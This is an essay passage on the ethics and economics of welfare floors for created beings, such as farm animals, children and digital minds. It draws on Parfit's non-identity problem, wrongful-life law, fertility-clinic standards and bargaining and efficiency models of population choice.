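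Parfit gives up the claim that a wrong act must be bad for someone. He proposes instead that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This supports a rule requiring a farmer to raise thirty sound chickens instead of thirty lame ones. It doesn't cover choices between different numbers of beings, such as forty at a welfare level of 5 or fifty at 2.5. Parfit thought that only a wider theory, which he called Theory X, could settle such cases.

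The 14-year-old could not have given *this* child a better start. Kavka's couple would not have conceived their child without expecting the money, but once it existed, they could have given it a better life by breaking the contract and keeping it.

Most beings below a welfare floor are in the slave child's position. The creator in the example gains 780 by making forty beings at 5. If it made fifty and kept them at 5, it would still gain 725. So the last ten would otherwise never exist only because the creator prefers the extra 55. A chicken from a breed that inevitably goes lame is more like the girl's baby, because no amount of spending would give it sound legs.

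### Rights that the creator knows will be violated

The philosopher James Woodward argues that the couple violate the child's rights even though they don't make it worse off. Everyone has a right not to be a slave, and the couple deliberately create a life in which someone will violate that right. He compares the couple to an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent wronged Smith even though the refusal saved his life.

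*Wrongful Life* (Archard, 2004) presents the argument that creating a child who will be unable to enjoy something they have a right to violates that right. Someone can violate a child's right either by denying the child the thing or by knowingly and avoidably putting the child in a situation where they can't enjoy it, and creating such a child does the second.

Woodward's ticket case shows that an act can wrong a person and still leave him better off, but it doesn't settle whether this is true when the benefit is foreseeable and the person can get it in no other way. The ticket agent did not know that the plane would crash, whereas Kavka's couple know that the contract will give their child a worthwhile life. Smith also had a claim to fair treatment before he reached the desk, while the child has no claims on anyone until it exists.

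Parfit's main objection to the appeal to rights is that the child might waive the right. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man born to a 14-year-old mother wrote angrily to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but his life was well worth living, and he found it outrageous to suggest that he should not have been born. Parfit says that if someone told this man that his mother had violated his right to a good start, he could reply "I waive this right". Parfit accepts that not everybody would react like this, so the appeal to rights keeps some force.

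A hen can't waive her rights, so somebody would have to do it for her. A surgeon may perform a heart operation on an unconscious patient who needs it because we assume the patient would agree, and we assume this because the operation is the patient's best option. But if a hen will live at 2.5 and could live at 5, nobody acting on her behalf would give up her claim to the difference. A digital mind might be able to say that it waives its rights, but if a company designs its copies to be content with very little, the company has decided their answer beforehand.

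A being does not waive its claim to the floor by saying, even sincerely, that it is glad to exist. Its existence may be worth having even if that claim is unmet. An employee may prefer a job in which her boss underpays her to no job, but the boss still owes her the missing wages. The philosopher David Velleman says similarly that a child who is glad to have been born has not given up its birthright.

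This reply works best when someone can still meet the claim, as with the employee's claim to her wages or the slave child's claim to freedom. The man who wrote to *The Times* could not have been born to a mature mother, so it is unclear what he would be asking for. Parfit thinks the objection to the mother's decision is about what she could have done for some other child.

The rights defence may also imply that too many acts are wrong. Suppose an enslaved couple cannot escape and know that any child they have will be a slave. If it is wrong to create someone whose rights others will violate, this couple act wrongly by having a child, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Hallie Liberto separates the cases by asking who is exploiting whom. Kavka's couple profit from their child's slavery, whereas the enslaved couple gain nothing. On this account, a company that saves money by keeping its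 beings at 2.5 is open to a charge of exploitation that does not apply to poor parents who can do no better.

Appealing to rights also limits how high a floor can go. Parfit thinks that if we use up some resources and people in later centuries still live much better than we do, no plausible theory gives them a right to live better still. A defender of a floor of 10 would have to show that a being at 9 is missing something it has a right to, not just something that would be good for it.

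### Harm without being worse off

Another defence is that creating a being can harm it even if its life is worth living. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines someone dropping gold bars from the sky as gifts, one of which hits you on the head. You may be glad to have the gold, but you have still been harmed. Elizabeth Harman, who takes a similar view, counts an act as harming someone if it causes them pain, disease, disability or another bad state, whether or not they end up worse off.

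Critics reply that Shiffrin's argument confuses surgery with assault because both involve cutting a person open. Shiffrin can answer by distinguishing harm done to prevent a worse harm from harm done to provide some other benefit. Someone may break a stranger's arm while pulling him out of a burning car, because the burns would be worse. Breaking his arm to make him richer is quite different, even if most people would accept the deal. Creating a being does not rescue it from anything, so the harms in its life are more like a broken arm inflicted to make someone richer.

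But every life includes some pain. A being at 15 will have been ill or frightened at some point, so on this view its creator has harmed it too. Some philosophers have developed Shiffrin's argument into a case against having children at all, though she seems unwilling to draw that conclusion. A legislature that wants to permit creation above 5 and forbid it below 5 needs an account that distinguishes between the two.

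The philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López argues that creating a child harms it if the child's welfare falls below some normal threshold. This account of harm fits the idea of a welfare floor. But if "normal" means typical, the threshold for a hen depends on how farmers already treat hens, and the standard would be lowest in the countries with the worst farms. If "normal" means something better than typical, the definition of harm doesn't determine the threshold, which then needs a separate argument.

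### Duties that come with the role

Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, base the complaint on what parents owe their children. Parents have a special responsibility to their child because of their special relationship with it and their great control over its life. People should therefore have a child only if they can give it a decent chance of a good life. Steinbock and McClamrock say that a loving parent could not justify creating a miserable child by saying that it won't long for death. Like defenders of the procreation asymmetry, they don't think anyone has to create a happy child.

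They have to answer the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. He discusses a woman who ignores her doctor's advice to postpone pregnancy until she recovers from an illness, and whose child is born with a withered arm. Feinberg thinks she acts wrongly, because she needlessly brings something bad into the world, but that she doesn't wrong the child. The child is glad to be alive, so if it claimed that its mother had a duty to wait, it would be claiming that she had a duty to bring about an outcome it considers worse.

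Steinbock and McClamrock reply that people can be treated unfairly even if they prefer what happened to the alternative. Suppose a district attorney frames an innocent man to further her career. He wins his appeal, writes a book about the case and becomes rich. He may be delighted with the outcome, but she still treated him unfairly.

Like Woodward's airline agent, the district attorney gets no credit for a benefit that came about by luck. The example therefore refutes the general principle that nobody can wrong you by bringing about what you prefer, but it doesn't show that Feinberg is mistaken about births. Steinbock and McClamrock claim only that it refutes the principle, and they base their case for unfairness on the parental role.

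A creator's role gives them duties only if taking on that role is a good reason to have those duties. This is easy to accept for parents, who choose to create someone helpless and then control nearly everything about the child's early life. A farmer controls even more of a hen's life, and for longer, and a company could control everything about a digital mind. Farmers and companies therefore have these duties too if the duties come from control and dependence, but may not if they come from the love we expect of parents. Control and dependence seem the better explanation, because an unloving parent has the same duty to feed a child.

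The standard this duty sets is less clear. "Decent" is vague even for children, and people have no shared idea of what a decent life is for a pig.

### Defending the rule by its effects

A legislature could also accept that the ten extra beings have no complaint and still enforce the floor because of its effects on everyone else. In the example, the creator who makes fifty beings at 2.5 instead of forty at 5 leaves each of the first forty 2.5 units worse off, a loss of 100 units in total. The ten extra lives add 25 units. So even on the total view, which counts those lives as a gain, breaking the rule reduces the beings' total welfare from 200 units to 125.

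Exempting only the ten and keeping the other forty at 5 would require inspectors to know which beings the creator would have made anyway. Every creator could say that it would not have made a particular being under the stricter rule, and nobody could check. If inspectors accepted that claim, the floor would protect nobody.

Parfit gives another reason not to worry about whether a rule helps particular individuals. He imagines that a government can afford only one of two medical programmes. In the first, doctors would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat it. In the second, doctors would test women before pregnancy for a condition that would disable any child they conceived while they had it. This condition can't be treated but always disappears within two months, so doctors would advise these women to wait. Under either programme, a thousand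 more children a year would be born without the disability. The first would cure children who were going to exist anyway, while the second would cause different children to be born. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. If he is right, a rule that leads breeders to replace lame chickens with the same number of sound ones is as good as a medicine that cures lameness.

Tim Mulgan, a philosopher who judges moral rules by the effects of most people accepting them, defends something close to the ordinary reaction. He thinks people naturally make two mistakes about future generations. They assume that the same people will exist whatever we do, and that an act can be wrong only if it makes someone worse off. The mistakes roughly cancel out, and people who make both will conserve resources and wait until they are ready to have children. So a society might do best to teach a moral code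 that includes both assumptions.

The defence by effects explains well why a legislature should not accept creators' excuses. But it can't show that a being at 2.5 has suffered an injustice, and it makes the right level of the floor depend on how many beings are never created because of it and whether that is a loss.

### What fertility clinics require

Fertility doctors face a practical version of the same problem, because if they refuse to treat a couple, the couple's child may never exist. The bioethicist Guido Pennings compared three standards for deciding whom to treat. The first requires the child to have a life better than none, the second a reasonably good life, and the third the best life possible. He favoured the second.

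Feinberg's account of wrongful birth leads to the least demanding standard. He imagines a proxy choosing on the infant's behalf, and counts the birth as a wrong only if reason *requires* the proxy to prefer non-existence, because all the interests the child could ever have are "doomed to defeat." Steinbock and McClamrock object that hardly any lives are that bad, since a child with severe and permanent pain might still have some interests that others could satisfy. They point out that even a life in slavery would meet the standard, so it would allow a clinic to treat Kavka's couple.

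The standard of the best life possible compares a child only with other children the same people could have. Under this standard, a couple who could have a child with a welfare level of 8 or a different child with a level of 12 should have the second. But if another couple's only possible child would have a level of 3, the standard gives them no reason not to have that child, since they could not have a child with a better life. The standard is therefore stricter than a floor of 5 for the first couple and more lenient for the second, and it does not guarantee any child a minimum level of welfare.

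Steinbock and McClamrock's decent minimum is the closest of the three to a welfare floor, but it concerns the child's prospects. They discuss Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder that usually appears between the ages of 35 and 50 and destroys control of body and mind over 15 to 20 years. The philosopher Laura Purdy thought that people at high risk of passing it on should not have children. The singer Arlo Guthrie, whose father died of it, had children when he had a 50% chance of having inherited it, so each child had a 25% chance. Steinbock and McClamrock imagine him reasoning that his own life had been good and would have been worth living even if he had the disease. They leave the case open because reasonable people can disagree about what risk is acceptable.

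Steinbock and McClamrock were firmer about women with HIV, concluding that it was wrong for them to conceive knowingly. In 1994, 20% to 30% of these women's babies caught the virus, and half of the infected children died within about 38 months of diagnosis. Many of the mothers were dying too. Drug treatment has since made transmission rare where women can get it, and keeps mothers alive to bring up their children. Most of these births would now meet the same minimum that ruled them out in 1994.

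Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a clinic may not treat a woman until it has taken account of the welfare of any child who may be born as a result, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level of welfare. It originally mentioned the child's need for a father, which Parliament replaced in 2008 with a need for supportive parenting. Clinics must also consider other children whom the birth may affect. The non-identity problem arises only for the possible child, because a couple's existing children will exist whether or not the clinic treats their parents. Refusing treatment can hardly improve the welfare of a child who will then never exist.

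In 1993, doctors in London refused to treat a 59-year-old woman because they thought she was too old for the emotional stress of motherhood. She went to a clinic in Rome and had twins on Christmas Day. The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, said a child "has a right to a suitable home." Steinbock and McClamrock thought the twins might well have one, and that people were applying a test to older mothers that they never applied to older fathers. Steinbock's later chapter *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions* mentions a proposal by the bioethicist Art Caplan for age limits on infertility treatment. The Rome case suggests that would-be parents might respond to such limits by traveling to a clinic the rule doesn't cover.

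Courts have had to decide whether a child can sue over its birth. In a wrongful-life claim, the child typically says that doctors failed to warn its parents of a genetic condition, or botched the tests that would have revealed it. Better advice would have led the parents to have a different child, or none, but would not have cured this one. Negligence law usually requires claimants to show that the defendant left them worse off, so most courts have rejected these claims.

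The California Supreme Court took a middle course in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). A specialist had wrongly told a couple that their first daughter could hear normally. Before they learned that she had hereditary deafness, they conceived a second daughter, who was also deaf. The court refused to award the second girl damages for being born deaf rather than not being born at all, but it allowed her to claim the extra cost of the teaching and equipment she would need.

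### Raising those who already exist

The court's decision separates two duties that a welfare floor combines: not to create a being that will live below the floor, and to raise a being to the floor once it exists.

Suppose that every argument for a duty not to create fails, and that the creator did nothing wrong in making the fiftieth being. The being is still worse off if the creator keeps it at 2.5 instead of raising it to 5, just as the earlier hen was worse off in a worse barn chosen to save money. The being therefore has an ordinary complaint of the kind that Feinberg and Boonin accept, and the non-identity problem doesn't affect that complaint.

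The creator may object that it made the being only because it expected to keep it cheaply. But few people would say that Kavka's couple should hand over their baby because it owes its life to the contract. Salt's pig similarly argues that being bred for food doesn't justify slaughtering it.

This argument shows that the being would be better off at 5, but not that the creator has to pay for it. A stranger could also raise its welfare, and few people think that strangers must bring every hen up to some level. The creator's role explains why the duty falls on the creator first. That role is less controversial after creation than before, since somebody now exists who depends on the creator. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life* considers children whose lives are not worth living but whose condition people can improve after birth. Even there, we can sensibly ask who should pay for the improvement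 without first deciding whether the child would have been better off never existing.

A duty to raise beings to the floor doesn't help those that nobody can raise that far. If a breed of chicken is bound to go lame, a farmer can relieve some of the pain but may be unable to bring the birds up to the floor of 5. A rule against breeding them would need one of the earlier defences. The defence by effects is the easiest to apply, because farmers can usually switch to a healthier breed.

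If creators can raise their beings' welfare, the duty to do so will affect how many they make. A creator that learns of the duty only after making fifty beings at 2.5 will have to pay 10 more for each, and all fifty will live at 5. But a creator that knows about it in advance will count the full cost of 60 per being and stop at forty, as it would under a floor of 5. So anyone who opposes that floor because it prevents ten beings from being created has the same reason to oppose this duty, although opposing the duty also means letting creators leave existing beings at 2.5.

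## Can a being that may never exist be a party to a bargain?

A creator who keeps a being at 2.5 when the law requires 5 might say that the being would have agreed to this, because otherwise it would not have existed. Salt's pig complained that nobody had consulted it, and the creator could reply that the pig would have said yes.

Bargaining theory has standard ways of working out what people would agree to. All of them require a list of the parties and a disagreement point for each party, and both are hard to specify when the parties include beings that may never exist.

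When a union bargains with an employer, the same people exist whatever they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that our decisions can affect the number of our contemporaries only by affecting how many survive. A bargain over a welfare floor, however, can change how many beings are created. In the numerical example, forty beings exist at a floor of 5 and twenty at a floor of 10. If only the twenty who exist either way vote, they choose 10. If all forty vote, half of them would not exist under a floor of 10 and would presumably prefer 5. The choice of floor therefore depends on who votes, but it also determines which of those voters will exist.

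### What a possible being would accept

A legislature could avoid this circle by considering one possible being at a time. The being's disagreement point is then non-existence, and it isn't clear that non-existence has any welfare value. Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, claims only that someone with a life worth living is not worse off than if they had never existed. That isn't enough for the Nash solution, which requires a number for non-existence to calculate the being's gain.

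Suppose the number is zero, as economists usually assume. In the numerical example, the creator gains 60 − *n* − 4*w* from the *n*th being, and the being gains *w*. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which gives *w* = (60 − *n*)/8. The first being gets about 7.4, the thirtieth 3.75 and the fifty-ninth 0.125. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures here. The fifty-ninth being has the same needs as the first but gets almost nothing, because the creator has so little use for it.

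Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the being could hold out for a better offer. A possible being can't refuse to exist. Even if one could insist on 7.4, the creator could choose from many others that would settle for less. Competition among them would push welfare down to just above zero, and the creator would make nearly sixty beings, about as many as under a floor of 0.

In practice the creator doesn't need an agreement. If talks with a possible being broke down, the creator could still make it and keep it at −5. With −5 as the disagreement point, the being would welcome almost any deal, but it stays at −5 because it has nothing to offer that the creator can't already take.

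Nothing about non-existence justifies giving it a higher value, such as 5, so that the being would reject any life worth less than that. Choosing that value would simply mean choosing a welfare floor and calling it a disagreement point. Unless someone builds in protection beforehand, bargaining therefore gets a possible being little more than a life barely worth living. A floor well above zero needs a different justification, such as the duties that come with control over a dependent being.

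### The contract that parent and child cannot sign

Sometimes a creator and a possible being would both gain from a deal but have no way of making it. This problem underlies Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's extreme case, in which children keep all their wages, so nobody has children and the old have no workers.

The model has two periods and many identical parents. A middle-aged parent starts with a stock of goods, consumes some, saves some as capital, and can spend some on rearing children. In the second period, the children work with the capital, while the parents, now old, live on the return on their savings.

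If parents can claim part of their children's wages, a child becomes an investment that competes with saving. In equilibrium, a unit of goods spent on a child has to bring the parent as much as a unit saved.

These figures are made up to fit the model. Each parent starts with 20 units of goods, rearing a child takes 1 unit, and output is 8 times the square root of the product of capital and the number of workers. Half the output goes to the owners of capital and half to the workers. If there will be any workers, a parent who cares equally about both periods consumes 10 units in middle age and invests the other 10.

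| Share of wages parents can claim | Children per parent | Each child earns | Each child keeps | Parent consumes when old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| one-ninth | 1 | 12 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| one-quarter | 2 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| all | 5 | 4 | 0 | 40 |

If the parent can claim one-quarter of each child's income, the parent saves 8 and rears two children. Output is 32, of which 16 goes to savings and 8 to each child, who hands 2 to the parent. The parent is far better off than with no claim. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt add that the children benefit too, if living on what they keep is better for them than not being born.

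The table resembles the one for welfare floors in that there are fewer children when each child keeps more. Here, though, workers also earn higher wages when they are scarce.

Parent and child would both gain from a contract in which the child promised 2 in return for its upbringing. But the child can't sign before it is born, and afterwards it has no reason to, because it already exists. Economists often expect people to bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever starts out with the property rights, a result known as the Coase theorem. Because parent and child can't make this bargain, who owns the child's wages can affect whether the outcome is efficient as well as who is rich.

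Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's main theorem covers many generations of parents who care about their children. The outcome is efficient if and only if the minimum transfer is not binding, meaning that parents would give at least that much anyway.

They prove that a binding minimum is inefficient by constructing a better outcome. Parents have slightly more children, and these newcomers hand over slightly more than their siblings do. The siblings keep what they had, and the newcomers live on the rest of what they add to output. The same step works with the table's numbers. With a claim of one-quarter, an extra child adds about 8 to output. Rearing the child takes 1 unit from the parent in middle age, which is worth 2 in old age. If the newcomer hands over 3, the parent gains 1, the siblings lose nothing, and the newcomer keeps about 5.

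The theorem doesn't imply that a higher minimum always leads to fewer births. The first parents to face it do have fewer children. But those children keep more of their wages, and their wages are higher because workers are scarcer, so they can afford larger families. In Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's illustrative case, the long-run birth rate rises with the minimum. A study of only the first generation after a new protection could therefore get the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

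### Who counts when economists call an outcome efficient

The usual test of efficiency compares how each person fares in two outcomes, which is impossible when some people exist in only one of them. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2004), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, propose two replacements, which Schoonbroodt and Tertilt use:

- An outcome is A-efficient (A for "alive") if no feasible alternative makes somebody who is alive in both outcomes better off and nobody who is alive in both worse off.
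- An outcome is P-efficient (P for "population") if no feasible alternative makes some potential person better off and no potential person worse off. This test counts people who are never born, so it needs a value for not being born.

For example, suppose that either one person exists and consumes 1 unit, or that person and a second person exist and consume half a unit each. The first outcome is better on the A-test, which counts only the person who exists in both outcomes, because that person consumes more. On the P-test, neither outcome is better than the other if not being born is worse than living on half a unit.

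Golosov and colleagues leave open how good or bad it is to be unborn. Its value could be zero, for example, or a fixed level that is better than some lives. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt assume that being born is always better. Golosov and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and if the unborn are indifferent to what happens to everyone else, an outcome that leaves out someone who would have existed can never be P-superior. The P-test therefore can't find that there are too many people. If not being born were the best thing that could happen to anyone, the test couldn't find that there are too few.

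An outcome can pass either test and still be grossly unfair. In one of Golosov and colleagues' examples, one of a family's two children consumes everything they both produce and the other consumes nothing. This is P-efficient because every alternative would make the first child worse off. In the last row of the table, the children keep nothing, but the outcome is A-efficient because any other would be worse for their parents. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt prove a similar result for parents who don't care about their children's welfare.

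Moving to an efficient outcome can also hurt people who already have a claim. If the law in the example gives parents all of their children's wages rather than a quarter, two children keep nothing instead of 6 each. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt acknowledge that abolishing the minimum transfer may leave every generation after the first worse off. They don't recommend giving parents full ownership, partly because it could allow child abuse, and they consider alternatives such as birth subsidies.

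In the earlier example, almost any welfare floor above zero fails the same tests. At a floor of 10, the creator makes twenty beings. If it could add a twenty-first and keep it at 2, the newcomer would be worth 79 and cost 48. The creator would gain 31 and the other twenty would lose nothing, so the floor is not A-efficient. If non-existence counts as zero, the floor isn't P-efficient either.

But adding sixty beings at −5 would also pass the A-test. The creator would gain another 1,770, the protected twenty would be unaffected, and the sixty wouldn't count because they don't exist in the original outcome. If being born is always better than not being born, the addition passes the P-test too. If non-existence is set at zero, it fails, because the sixty would be worse off than if they had never been created. So when an economist calls a floor inefficient, that may mean only that the creator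 could gain by creating badly-off beings.

Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, replies directly to Schoonbroodt and Tertilt. He treats the number assigned to an unborn person as the lowest welfare at which adding them would not make society worse, and he sets it no lower than the welfare of the worst-off living member of their generation. Adding a twenty-first being at 2 therefore makes society worse, because the others are at 10. On this version of the P-test, many outcomes with a binding minimum are efficient. The exceptions occur in economies that accumulate too much capital. In other economies, efficiency gives no reason to reduce children's rights.

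Pérez-Nievas also collects results that make the A-test look unattractive as a guide to policy. When resources are fixed, the test leads to an economy in which population growth keeps people poor. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez showed that if parents care about only a limited number of generations of descendants, every A-efficient outcome leaves some people with incomes near zero.

His alternative is fairer to newcomers, but that fairness comes from his assumption. He acknowledges that any such test involves a value judgment. The test also protects equality more than welfare. Under his test, adding a being at 9 to twenty at 10 makes society worse, even if a life at 9 is excellent. Yet nothing in his assumption rules out adding another being at −5 to a population already at −5. A legislature that adopted this test would still have to decide where to set the floor.

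### Choosing rules without knowing who one will be

The philosopher John Rawls tried to remove bargaining power from the contract by asking which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Tremmel (2013) points out that this makes the contract a choice rather than a negotiation, because nobody knows anything that would give them a reason to haggle. A possible being's weak position then no longer matters, but the theory must still specify who is behind the veil. Arrhenius and Andersson argue in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that for theories like Rawls's, deciding whom to include in the "we" is crucial.

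In the numerical example, suppose eighty possible beings choose a floor, each thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, and non-existence counts as zero. Half of them will exist at a floor of 5 and a quarter at a floor of 10, so each expects 2.5 in both cases. The best choice is 7.5, which gives each an expectation of about 2.8 and is also the best floor on the total view. If only beings that will actually exist are behind the veil, each can take its existence for granted and wants the highest average. They would choose a floor of 14.75, at which only one being exists. So the veil can't settle the dispute between the total and average views, because deciding who stands behind it already favors one of them.

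Rawls thought that on most questions, people behind the veil should choose the principle with the best worst case. Eighty possible beings that followed this rule would rank floors of 0, 5 and 10 equally, since the worst case under each would be zero. They would insist only on avoiding a life below zero.

According to *Justice and Future Generations*, Rawls thought that an assembly of every generation would stretch fantasy too far. He assumed instead that everyone behind the veil of ignorance belonged to the same generation but didn't know which one.

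*Derek Parfit's objections to John Rawls* summarizes Parfit's objection that this method can't handle choices about population size. Suppose the options are a world of a thousand very happy people and a world of a million who are each somewhat less happy. Someone behind the veil assumes that they will exist in both worlds, so they have an obvious reason to prefer the first. They ignore the possibility of existing only in the second, and the two sides' dispute is about whether that possibility matters.

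Adding possible people to the assembly would remove this bias. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, report two objections to doing so: it gives a say to people whom the principles will never govern, and it requires them to compare existing with not existing. The first objection is less convincing for a rule about creation, because the choice of rule determines which of these people it will govern. The second is the same difficulty that affected the Nash solution.

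Leaving possible people out of the bargain can lead to an empty future. Gustafsson and Mogensen imagine a first generation that can either consume everything and have no descendants, or save and create a second generation that will live much better. People behind the veil know that they exist whatever they choose, and that the second generation exists only if they choose to save. They can therefore work out that they belong to the first generation, and self-interest leads them to choose not to save or have descendants. Rawls later required people to choose a principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed, but this doesn't help because there were no earlier generations.

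Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution is to suppose that the choice doesn't cause anything. People behind the veil treat it as evidence about which principles their society follows, and choose the principle they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. Learning that they had chosen saving would be good news, because they may then turn out to belong to the richer second generation.

They still have to decide how much weight to give a generation that may never exist. Suppose that not saving gives a welfare of 5 for certain, while saving puts the first generation at 1 and has an even chance of producing a second at 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three methods:

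- Count the two generations equally, however unlikely the second is. Saving is worth (1 + 13)/2 = 7.
- Count equally the three positions someone might occupy, which are the first generation with successors, the second generation, and the first without successors. Saving is worth (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5.
- Take the average welfare in each outcome, then weight it by the probability of that outcome. Saving is worth half of 7 plus half of 1, which is 4.

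So saving is better than not saving under the first method, equally good under the second and worse under the third. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the first two methods because, over a series of choices, both can lead people to follow a plan that leaves everyone worse off than another available plan with the same population. That leaves the third, which favors the option with the highest expected average welfare.

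When only the created beings count, this brings back the floor of 14.75 and the population of one. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that people behind the veil would be unmoved by the usual objections to the average view, since they want only to do well for themselves. But Gustafsson and Mogensen concede that those objections may count against this whole kind of contract theory. That seems the better conclusion, because the veil was meant to protect people from rules that suit somebody else, and a rule that admits one being and excludes the rest seems a poor way to do that.

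### Cooperation between overlapping generations

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier bases his theory on bargaining. He argues that moral rules are constraints that self-interested people would accept because everyone gains from cooperating. People alive now can't cooperate with anyone born three hundred years from now, but each generation overlaps with the next. Parents deal with their children, who later deal with their own children, and so on indefinitely.

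Overlap also matters in Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's model. If parents who care about their children never live alongside them as working adults, a minimum transfer of zero never binds. But Gauthier's chain connects people who already exist when they deal with one another. It gives nobody a reason to create the next people in the chain, and possible beings have no say in how many people it includes. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

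His theory does limit where bargaining may start. No one may begin with an advantage gained by making someone else worse off than that other person would have been without them. This protects a farmer from a thief, because the farmer would have kept his crop without the thief. It does little for a created being, which would not exist without its creator. By that standard, a creator who keeps it at 0.1 has not made it worse off.

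A being has some power to bargain if it can withhold something after it exists. A grown child can refuse to support its parents, but a hen can't stop laying eggs to protest how it is treated.

### Would the being agree to repay its cost?

A creator could use hypothetical consent to argue for a lower floor. The thirtieth being in the example is worth 70 to the creator but costs 80 at a floor of 10, so the creator won't make it. If the being accepted 7.5 units of welfare instead of 10, the creator would save 10 and break even. The being can't sign a contract, but the creator might say that the law should treat it as having agreed to the lower level. Most people see nothing wrong with adult children helping to support the parents who paid for their upbringing, and a child in the model who keeps 6 of the 8 it earns doesn't seem wronged.

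But the same consent would cover far worse terms. If non-existence counts as zero, the being would also have agreed to 5, or to 0.1. The argument implies that the being would accept a payment of 2.5, but it gives the creator no reason to stop at that amount.

The law faces a similar problem when a doctor treats an unconscious stranger. American courts have allowed the doctor to charge a reasonable fee, although the patient would presumably have given everything he owned to stay alive. What someone would have agreed to in desperation is a bad guide to what they owe. The doctor also has a stronger claim than a creator does, because the patient already existed and needed help. A creator is more like a decorator who paints a house while the owners are on holiday and then bills them. The owners may love the color, but the decorator chose to incur the cost.

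The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If someone would have agreed to the terms, that may help show that the terms are fair, but it doesn't bind that person as a signature would. To defend a repayment from the being, the creator therefore has to show that it is fair, and the being's imagined consent adds little.

Limiting the debt to what the being cost, with interest, isn't enough to make the bargain fair, because the being may still be left with nothing to live on. When parents in the table can claim a quarter of a child's wages, savings earn a return of 2, so a child that cost 1 repays 2 and keeps 6. When parents can claim all of the wages, they have so many children that wages fall to 4 and the return on savings rises to 4. A child that cost 1 then owes 4 with interest, which takes its entire wage.

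International law gives a rough guide to when repayment becomes servitude. Under a 1956 United Nations convention, work pledged against a debt is bondage if its reasonable value does not go toward paying off the debt, or if nobody has limited how long the work will last and what it will involve. The definition also covers a debtor who pledges the services of a person under his control. A creator does something close to this when it borrows against the future labor of a being it is about to make.

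Even a debt that passes this test would be harder to justify for a created being than for an emigrant. Many indentured servants in colonial America worked four to seven years to pay for their passage. The conditions were often brutal, but those who signed had some chance to judge the terms and stay at home. A created being never has that chance, so somebody else has to protect it from bad terms.

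One option is to let the creator recover its costs only from earnings that would otherwise lift the being above the floor. If a being's earnings would support a life at 12.5 and the floor is 10, the creator could take the equivalent of 2.5 units. This would make creation cheaper without lowering the minimum, although it wouldn't help a being whose earnings could never lift it above the floor. Letting the debt push the being below the floor would mean relying on an argument from consent that would also justify Kavka's slave contract, since the child in that case has a life worth living and would presumably have agreed to the terms.

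## How does a floor change a bargain among principals who disagree about creating beings?

Principals who disagree about how many beings to create can bargain over the number, but the possible beings can't take part. A welfare floor changes what each principal gains from a deal. It also gives some principals reasons unrelated to the beings' welfare to want a higher or lower floor.

### Dividing a fixed stock

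In an invented example, principals A and B have 1,600 units of resources to divide, and both get nothing if they can't agree. A cares only about how many beings it creates, and B only about how many units it keeps. The law has already set a floor. As in the earlier example, creating a being takes 40 units at a floor of 0 and 80 units at a floor of 10.

Under the Nash solution, A and B choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If A receives *x* units and a being costs *c*, A gains *x*/*c* beings and B gains 1,600 − *x* units. The product, *x*(1,600 − *x*)/*c*, is largest when *x* is 800, whatever a being costs. So A and B each receive 800 units at either floor, and A creates twenty beings at a floor of 0 and ten at a floor of 10.

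B loses nothing when the floor rises, because doubling the amount of stock each being requires halves A's gain from every possible division. This is equivalent to measuring A's gains on a different scale, and the Nash solution does not depend on scale, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also splits the stock equally at both floors.

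The result changes if one principal wants only a limited amount. Suppose A wants exactly ten beings. Creating them takes 400 units at a floor of 0 and 800 at a floor of 10, so the higher floor reduces B's share from 1,200 units to 800 and leaves the number of beings the same. If instead B has no use for more than 160 units, A gets the other 1,440 and creates 36 beings at a floor of 0, or 18 at a floor of 10.

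*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes a compromise that relies on people being like this last B. It would give 99.99% of resources to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into welfare, and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing compared with giving the digital minds everything. The paper suggests that ordinary people might find the split at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% worth far more than all the wealth in the world today.

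The floor can matter much more if the principals' gains are added instead of multiplied. Adding requires a common unit, so suppose a being counts for as much as 60 units of resources. If creating a being takes 40 units, each unit given to A adds 1.5 to the total, while each unit given to B adds 1, so A gets the whole stock and creates forty beings. If a higher floor raises the requirement to 80 units, each unit given to A adds only 0.75, so B gets everything and A creates no beings. Under the Nash solution, the same rise in the floor only halves the number of beings created.

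The bargain also depends on what each principal can expect without a deal (the disagreement point). Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers factions that will fight for total control if they don't reach a deal, so each one's chance of winning determines the least it will accept. If B had an 80% chance of taking the whole stock, A could get only 320 units, enough for eight beings at a floor of 0 or four at a floor of 10. A principal who thought forty beings were four times as good as twenty would rather fight for an even chance of the whole stock than accept half of it for certain, though Tomasik thinks such principals are rare.

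### A floor that works as a ban

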